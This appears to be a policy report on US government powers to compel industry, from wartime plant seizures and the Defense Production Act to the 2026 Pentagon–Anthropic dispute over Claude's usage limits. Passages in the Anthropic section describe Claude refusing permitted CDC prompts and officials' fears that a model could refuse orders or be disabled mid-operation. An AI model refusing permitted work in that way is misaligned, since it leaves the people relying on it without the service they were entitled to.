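2. **Overlapping research and construction.** The government had to build before the research was finished, so two agencies could not direct the two kinds of work separately.
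3. **First claim on scarce resources.** The project could not succeed unless it outranked other war programs for materials, factory capacity and skilled people.
4. **Exclusive control.** The government wanted to decide who could know about, own and use the technology, including after the war, and would not leave those rights with contractors.
5. **Decisive military use.** The country's leaders believed that the weapon could decide the war and that an enemy might build it first.

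## Seized plants and compulsory orders: the force behind wartime contracts

Unlike OSRD, the War and Navy Departments had the power to compel manufacturers, and between 1941 and 1945 the government took over dozens of private businesses. These seizures, and the orders that companies could not legally refuse, are the main evidence that the United States did not mobilize by contract alone.

### Orders that a company had to accept

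In September 1940 Congress passed the Selective Training and Service Act, which began the country's first peacetime draft. Section 9 let the president, through the War or Navy Department, order a product from any company that usually made such things or could make them. The company had to fill the order ahead of its other work and at a reasonable price. If it refused, the president could seize the plant and run it, paying the owner compensation. The managers responsible could also go to prison for up to three years.

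Section 9 covered products and materials and did not mention research. A department could order a thousand radio sets of a known design, count the deliveries and take over the factory if the sets did not arrive. It would have been much harder to prove that a company had disobeyed an order to invent something.

The section was also poorly suited to strikes, because a company whose workers walked out had not refused an order. In response, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith-Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto in June 1943. *Seasons Past* (McCloskey, 2020) connects the law to public anger over wildcat strikes, which are strikes held without union approval. The act let the president seize any plant, mine or other facility important to the war if a labor dispute interrupted production, and it made encouraging a strike at a seized facility a crime. The government had to return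 the property within 60 days of restoring normal production.

The Act also limited what the government could do with a business it had seized. According to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the agency in charge generally had to keep the existing terms of employment, and only the National War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime labor disputes, could change them.

### Three seizures

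In June 1941 workers at North American Aviation, an aircraft manufacturer in Inglewood, California, went on strike over pay while federal mediators were still working on the dispute. On 9 June Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared away the pickets. An Army officer took formal charge, while the company's managers kept running production. The Army returned the plant on 2 July. Since the company had not refused an order, Roosevelt relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, defended the decision.

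FEE, a free-market foundation hostile to unions, says that in both this seizure and another in 1941, at Federal Shipbuilding in New Jersey, unions struck so that the government would take over the plants and run them as the unions wished. That does not fit North American, where soldiers broke the strike. It is more plausible for Federal Shipbuilding, because the company there had rejected a pro-union clause that federal mediators recommended.

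The S. A. Woods Machine Company, a Boston firm that made shells for the Army, lost its plant in August 1942 because its managers defied the War Labor Board. The board had ordered a "maintenance of membership" clause, which required union members to stay in the union until the contract ran out. The managers also refused to cooperate with the Army, so it brought in another company to run the plant. By late 1944 the Army's Ordnance Department was tired of the job, but the owners still rejected the board's terms. Returning the plant would have restarted the dispute, so the Army held it until the war ended.

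The government twice seized parts of Montgomery Ward, a chain of stores and mail-order business. In April 1944 the company refused the National War Labor Board's order to extend an expired union contract, and Roosevelt sent in the Department of Commerce. Soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. Two weeks later the workers voted to keep their union, and the government left at once. Avery then refused several terms of the old contract, including maintenance of membership, and in December the board referred the case to Roosevelt again.

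The War Department did not want to run a mail-order business, arguing that it would divert troops from fighting and damage the Army's standing with the public. Roosevelt chose the War Department anyway because Commerce had failed. He also feared that workers in war plants would strike in sympathy. In a statement held by The American Presidency Project, he condemned "strikes by employers against their Government".

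The Army took over on 28 December 1944 and got no help from management. It confiscated the company's records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and extended the seizure to sites outside the dispute that the others needed to operate. A federal district court ruled the seizure illegal because the company sold goods and did not produce them. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June 1945, but disputes over the company's revenue still slowed the Army. The Army left in October 1945, two months after it had asked to, with most of the union's demands in effect.

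In these cases, much depended on whether the managers cooperated. The Army's history reports that in most seizures the company did cooperate and ran the plant as the Army's agent, so production changed very little. When managers resisted, the Army had trouble running even a department store.

### Seizures and research

Roosevelt made "dozens of seizures", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The exact total depends on how one counts, since one order might cover a single factory and another most of the country's coal mines, as in May 1943. Labor disputes caused the large majority, with either workers or managers at fault. A few had other causes. The Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because it was badly behind on aircraft deliveries, and returned it about a month later under new management.

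None of the well-known seizures involved a research laboratory. In December 1943, for example, the Army seized a Baltimore plant belonging to Western Electric, OSRD's largest company contractor, after white workers went on strike to demand segregated toilets. The Army held the plant for about three months, but Bell Telephone Laboratories, which did research for Western Electric, stayed under its own management.

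The nearest thing to an exception was General Aniline and Film, an American maker of dyes and photographic film that the German company IG Farben controlled. In 1942 the government took almost all of its shares as enemy property and appointed new directors, who also controlled its research. The government did not sell the shares until 1965. The takeover came closer to nationalization than any of the plant seizures, but the government acted because the owner was German.

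The evidence therefore supports the usual account of wartime research, which the government got by agreement, but supports it less well for production. Thousands of manufacturers signed contracts and never faced a seizure, but any of them could have received a compulsory order. Nobody can tell how many accepted terms they disliked for that reason, so the number of seizures understates the effect of the law.

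### Pressure without seizure

A young physicist who left a war laboratory for other work risked losing his draft deferment, because it depended on his job. His employer had to request the deferment, and his local draft board could refuse. The government sometimes used the draft openly as a punishment, as when it inducted a strike leader or threatened men in inessential jobs under a "work or fight" policy. The Army, much of Congress and much of the public disliked this use of the draft, and according to the Army's official history, it probably did little good.

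The War Department wanted a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to war work. One early proposal covered all able-bodied men and women from 18 to 65. Roosevelt came to support the idea, but Congress never passed such a law, so the government had to draft a scientist before it could place him in a particular laboratory against his will. The Army assigned drafted technicians to Los Alamos, where they worked in uniform beside civilian physicists. Congress let the power to draft expire in 1973, so the government would need a new law to draft AI researchers.

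Companies felt similar pressure through their supplies. The War Production Board decided who got steel, copper and aluminum, and in February 1942 it ended the production of civilian cars. After that, a car company needed war contracts to keep its factories busy, even if no one had threatened it.

The government could use patented inventions first and pay for them later. Under a 1910 law, a patent owner could sue the government for compensation but could also ask a court to stop the company making the product for the government. In April 1918 Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that such a court order could hold up vital supplies. Congress amended the law that July so that the owner could no longer sue the supplier and could only claim "reasonable and entire compensation" from the government.

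Chappell and Kenyon report in *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime* that the last patent case over military purchases in the First World War did not end until December 1944. Court judgments over the War Department's purchases in that war totaled less than $2.9 million. The two lawyers had worked on patents for the Navy and the Army during the Second World War, when the services preferred to settle early. If the government was clearly using a valid patent on a large scale, the services asked the owner for a license and nearly always got one, often without paying royalties on wartime purchases. Owners had little to gain from refusing because they could not stop production.

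The law is still in force as section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, and it now covers copyrights too. The government could use it to run an AI lab's patented training method without permission, but the law does not require a lab to reveal its model weights or any method it keeps secret.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The wartime seizure powers expired after World War II, and in 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to seize the steel industry without them. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He believed a stoppage would endanger national defense because nearly all weapons needed steel. The companies sued.

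In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority found that no law authorized the seizure, and that Congress had considered giving the government such a power over labor disputes in 1947 and refused. Jackson, by then a justice, argued in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress (*Youngstown Jackson Concurrence*). Lawyers still rely on that opinion. Truman's lawyers had cited the North American seizure, which Jackson had defended as attorney general in 1941. Jackson replied that the aircraft company had been under binding contracts with the government, and that in any case his earlier arguments did not bind him as a judge.

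*Youngstown* left Congress free to authorize seizures, and Jackson pointed out that Congress had already done so for plants whose owners refused compulsory government orders. He was referring to section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which closely copied the 1940 provision and is still law. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the atomic program. A 1916 law gives the president similar powers when the country is at war or war is imminent. In January 1991, as the Gulf War approached, President George H. W. Bush used both laws to keep military orders ahead of civilian ones because the Defense Production Act had lapsed.

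A government at war could try to use these older laws against an AI lab, but it would have to persuade a court that model weights, or access to a model over the internet, count as an article or material. Taking possession of a "plant" might achieve little if the lab rented its computers from a cloud company.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It let four of the act's seven titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government thereby lost its powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit.

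| Power | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Make a company accept a defense order and fill it before those of other customers | Companies can normally reject an order for something they do not supply |
| Allocation (Title I) | Decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed | Hardly any use since the Korean War, so few court rulings |
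| Funding (Title III) | Pay for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies | Congress must supply the money |
| Information requests (Title VII) | Require companies to report on their products and capacity | Gives no right to the products themselves |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Protect competitors from antitrust law while they cooperate for defense | Companies can decline |
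| Requisition (Title II) | Take property and pay for it | Expired in 1953 |

Priority orders are routine in military purchasing. A company that willfully disobeys one risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk a year in prison. Its other customers cannot sue it for delays that the order causes. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

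Funding for the Defense Production Act has grown quickly. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The money can fund work far from the battlefield. In October 2026 the administration offered up to $150 million to oil refineries, as announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

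Voluntary agreements are the closest modern equivalent of the document that protected the penicillin companies in 1943. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The war with Iran had depleted American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). A similar agreement could let AI labs share security methods or pool computing power without fear of antitrust suits.

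Most of the Act is temporary, and as of early December 2026 those parts were due to expire on 11 December. An annual defense law had extended them to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended them to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed it on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress seemed likely to pass another temporary extension, into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

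The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but they can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The section on voluntary agreements is permanent.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could then use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would do little to protect an AI lab in wartime, because presidents declare national emergencies easily and a war would justify one.

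### Could the Act compel an AI lab?

The most detailed analysis of this question dates from February 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He never issued an order, so no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, treats it as settled that the government can make a lab serve it before other customers, so long as it buys the same product they do. It is disputed whether the government can order changes to the product, or make a company supply something it does not already sell.

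Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, replies that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and has not. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports him because it lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also become skeptical when the executive branch claims large powers under vague laws. The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

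Suppose a lab sells its model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the government wants it without that condition. The government could argue that it is ordering the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. It could also use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The lab would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody. The regulation also helps the lab, since a company may normally refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein leans toward the government because the allocation power is so broad.

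**Handing over the weights.** The Act's definition of materials includes products and the technical information that goes with them, so the government could claim that it covers a copy of a model's weights. The claim would be strongest against a lab that already installs its models in customers' data centers, because the weights would then be close to an existing product. A lab that sells only online access could say that it does not supply weights to anyone. It could also argue that demanding a permanent copy amounts to requisition, a power that Congress let expire in 1953, and *Youngstown* shows that judges take such decisions by Congress seriously. The government could reply that it was buying a copy and leaving the lab with the original.

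Even if the government won, it would have to pay. In 1984, in a case brought by Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A court would struggle to price the weights of a frontier model because almost nobody sells them.

**Retraining the model.** Some of a model's restrictions come from its training, so it may refuse a request even when the contract allows it. An order to train these refusals out would be the weakest of the three demands because it would require work on a new product. The government could respond that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It also has a better legal basis than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only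 fills gaps in court procedure, and one judge refused on the ground that Congress had chosen not to give the government this authority. The Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel.

The lab could also argue that training a model involves choosing which values it expresses, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids the government to dictate those choices. The courts have not settled this question. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat against Anthropic probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. Their judgment concerns the threat's political significance and does not show how a court would rule.

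An order to retrain a model also faces Robert Patterson's 1945 objection to compelling research. Engineers who opposed the order could comply slowly or badly, and a judge would struggle to tell reluctance from honest failure. An order to drop usage limits would need much less cooperation, because the lab would mostly have to change a contract and perhaps some software filters.

A lab that received a formal order would probably obey under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a court to block the order within days. Baker notes that officials may not need to issue one, since the possibility of using a power can be enough to get an agreement. The threat could also weaken support for the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement behind a strong law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From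 Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In a major war, though, Congress might write the missing powers into law, as it did for strikes in 1943.

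## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over contract terms in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. The Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company but never did. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and began removing Claude from its systems.

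The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, is the fullest public account of the dispute. It quotes both sides' emails and memos, and the government did not dispute most of its facts. The order uses the administration's name for the department, the Department of War.

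### An agreement with two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department.

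Claude's users had to accept a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military typed into Claude. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block anything.

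Claude could still refuse requests because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, although Lin found no sign that the agency had seen malice or negligence in it.

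### The "any lawful use" term

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

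Under such a term, only the law limits what the military may do with a model, and Anthropic thought the law left gaps. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy commercial records on millions of people and use a model to turn them into individual profiles far faster than analysts could. American law also does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and Anthropic believed Claude was not reliable enough to control one.

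Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. In one email, Amodei wrote that the proposals were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and were not meant to second-guess how the department conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

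The argument also became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

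If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied it was a danger.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

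The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on them. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred defense contractors from selling Anthropic anything, including office furniture. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

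Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here." The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 6 March the department's chief information officer had ordered Claude removed from all department systems within 180 days.

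Civilian agencies moved faster, with the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others cutting off access within days. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Whether the country was at war

American forces were already fighting Iran when Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they did not get to weigh in on whether "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. In April, judges in Washington wrote of "an active military conflict". The war made changing suppliers riskier, but it did not cause the disagreement, since negotiations had begun months earlier.

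The military had also been using Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to the April court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a 2 March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in warfighting systems during active operations. Since the department still needed up to six months to phase Claude out, it was very probably using it when the fighting with Iran began.

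Claude's role in that war is less clear. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Lin's order describes but does not name the operation Anthropic's executive had asked about.

### Two laws, two designations

Hegseth used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

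| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect on Anthropic | Excluded it from contracts involving national security systems | Excluded Claude from the department's information systems, including those that contractors run |
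| Court | The federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress was worried about foreign components in military networks, and the department's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Before using the law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

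The 2018 law is broader because it covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, might interfere with a system. The law normally requires the government to warn a company and let it respond before acting, but the department relied on an exception that lets an agency delay the warning if national security is urgently at stake.

### The ruling against the government

Lin temporarily blocked all the measures on 26 March and struck down most of them on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

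A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

Anthropic's evidence on motive came mostly from the government's own statements. When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days later. The memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons a manageable negotiation had become a security threat.

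The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under the restrictions for two years while granting Anthropic high security clearances. The department had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, but that risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the new terms.

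Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before use. In court the government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

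Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. The government won on a few points, including whether the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as Anthropic claimed. The order left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI in wartime. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that defense contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts, even though Lin's injunction had suspended the wider bans.

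At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had overreached.

The judges divided the same way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The opinion cited Hegseth's "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation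 claim. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a risk.

The two courts applied different laws and also read the government's motives in opposite ways. Given the evidence in Lin's court, it looks unlikely that Anthropic would suddenly switch Claude off. A sudden disruption is more plausible if a model refuses an order because of its training, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control. However, Lin noted that the department tests each model with realistic prompts before using it, which should catch many of these refusals.

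On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the court's active judges, to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the warning that Congress required.

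The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts turn down most such requests.

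The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect until the court acts. Lin's ruling has removed the government-wide ban, the other designation, and the order barring contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

### The case for the department

Officers need to know in advance what their equipment will do. If a company can forbid certain uses, officers have to plan around its policies as well as the law and their orders. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Under that arrangement, an officer who needed the exception during an attack would have to wait for the company to answer.

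Another argument rests on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

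If a company builds Claude into a targeting system, Claude's limits apply to the military's use of that system unless the military makes the contractor remove the model. The department therefore could not solve the problem just by ending its own contract with Anthropic, and had a reason to extend the exclusion to its contractors' military work.

The order to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic went far beyond this, as did the ban at civilian agencies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

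### The case for Anthropic

The government usually accepts the conditions that sellers attach to commercial software. Anthropic had tested its models and thought they would make mistakes in lethal autonomous warfare. It said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. The department could have declined the terms and bought another model, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

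Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits. Michael's complaint that the company had questioned an operation rested on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic and its supporters also worried about how the punishment would affect others. In Lin's court, 38 people working in AI warned that it would discourage open debate about AI's risks. The appeals court received briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. It received one brief for the government. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert 2026), published by the conservative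 American Enterprise Institute, criticized officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media.

The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the ruling, since a company with no foreign ties and no record of sabotage can now lose its defense business because of the terms it offers.

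Neither side denies that the department may refuse to buy Claude, but they disagree about whether the government may take further action against a company that rejects its terms.

### A comparison with the refusals of 1940

When companies refused the NDRC's patent terms in 1940, the committee replaced the terms with the long-form clause. In 2026 the government instead excluded Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

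The companies' different demands explain part of the contrast. In 1940 companies wanted to own their inventions and sell them to civilians. The military gave up very little by agreeing, because its free license did not limit how the Army or Navy used an invention. Anthropic's two limits would have restricted military operations, and there is no evidence that Bush's committee would have accepted such limits.

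Leo Szilard's case is a closer wartime parallel. He tried to use his reactor patent to gain influence, and Groves made him sign it over. During the Second World War, the government let contractors keep property but gave them no say in how it fought.

The department also had more alternatives than the NDRC. In 1940 several leading companies refused at the same time, and they employed many of the engineers the committee needed, so replacing them would have taken time. In 2026 only Anthropic held out, and Hegseth told the company so. If every frontier AI lab had insisted on the same limits, the department's choice would have been more like the one the NDRC faced in 1940.

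The two governments were also buying different things. The NDRC needed companies to put their best people on unsolved problems, which requires goodwill. The department already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so it could risk a dispute with the company while it looked for a replacement. It would have had less freedom to do so if it had depended on Anthropic's researchers to build something new.

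The Defense Department and AI developers also disagreed over intellectual property in late 2025, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. That dispute might still end as the one in 1940 did. There is more room for compromise over ownership because a company can give the military what it needs and keep its commercial business.

### Exclusion as an alternative to seizure

Excluding a company is much easier than seizing it. The government pays no compensation and does not need the managers' cooperation, which the Army lacked when it seized Montgomery Ward. The company keeps its staff, computers and model weights but loses government business and perhaps the trust of other customers. Its competitors can see the consequences of refusing.

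When the government stops doing business with a company, however, it loses the product, and in this case it soon wanted a newer one. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

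The government can therefore realistically threaten to exclude a company only while others can supply something nearly as good. In a larger war, if one lab were clearly ahead of its competitors, shutting it out could hurt the armed forces more than it hurt the lab. The government would then have to accept some of the lab's terms or compel it to supply its model.

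## How the US government works with AI labs now

After its break with Anthropic, the Defense Department announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with eight other companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Over the next five months, President Trump issued an executive order on testing new models and a directive on AI in national security, signed a voluntary accord with company leaders, and created a task force. Most of these arrangements concern models that the labs have built or are building for their own customers, whereas OSRD paid for research that nobody had yet done.

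### Eight companies on classified networks

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns the AI lab xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. These companies agreed to supply the military's secret and most highly classified networks for "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He had looked for both open-source and proprietary models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can keep running it, so its maker cannot withdraw it during a dispute.

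Most of the eight companies are supplying models, chips or cloud services they already sell, so the agreements look more like the Navy's radar orders to Raytheon than like OSRD's contract with MIT.

The department did not disclose how much it would pay the companies, if anything, whereas Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a public ceiling of $200 million. Some of the eight already had contracts on 1 May, while others were still settling the details. Tom's Hardware reported that Google had amended an existing contract. OSRD also let work begin before the paperwork was finished, but its contractors knew that it intended to repay their costs.

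On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that the department had given no details of the eight contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), she requested the full text of each and asked whether the terms were identical and whether the department had offered any company language that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether officials had discussed that award with the president's son Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives.

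Senator Kilgore made a similar complaint about favoritism at OSRD. The NDRC could cite its national survey of universities, but in its announcement the department gave no reason for its choices except that the companies were among the world's leaders.

### Two versions of "any lawful use"

OpenAI published part of its February contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI runs them in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, with its own safety filters, which it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

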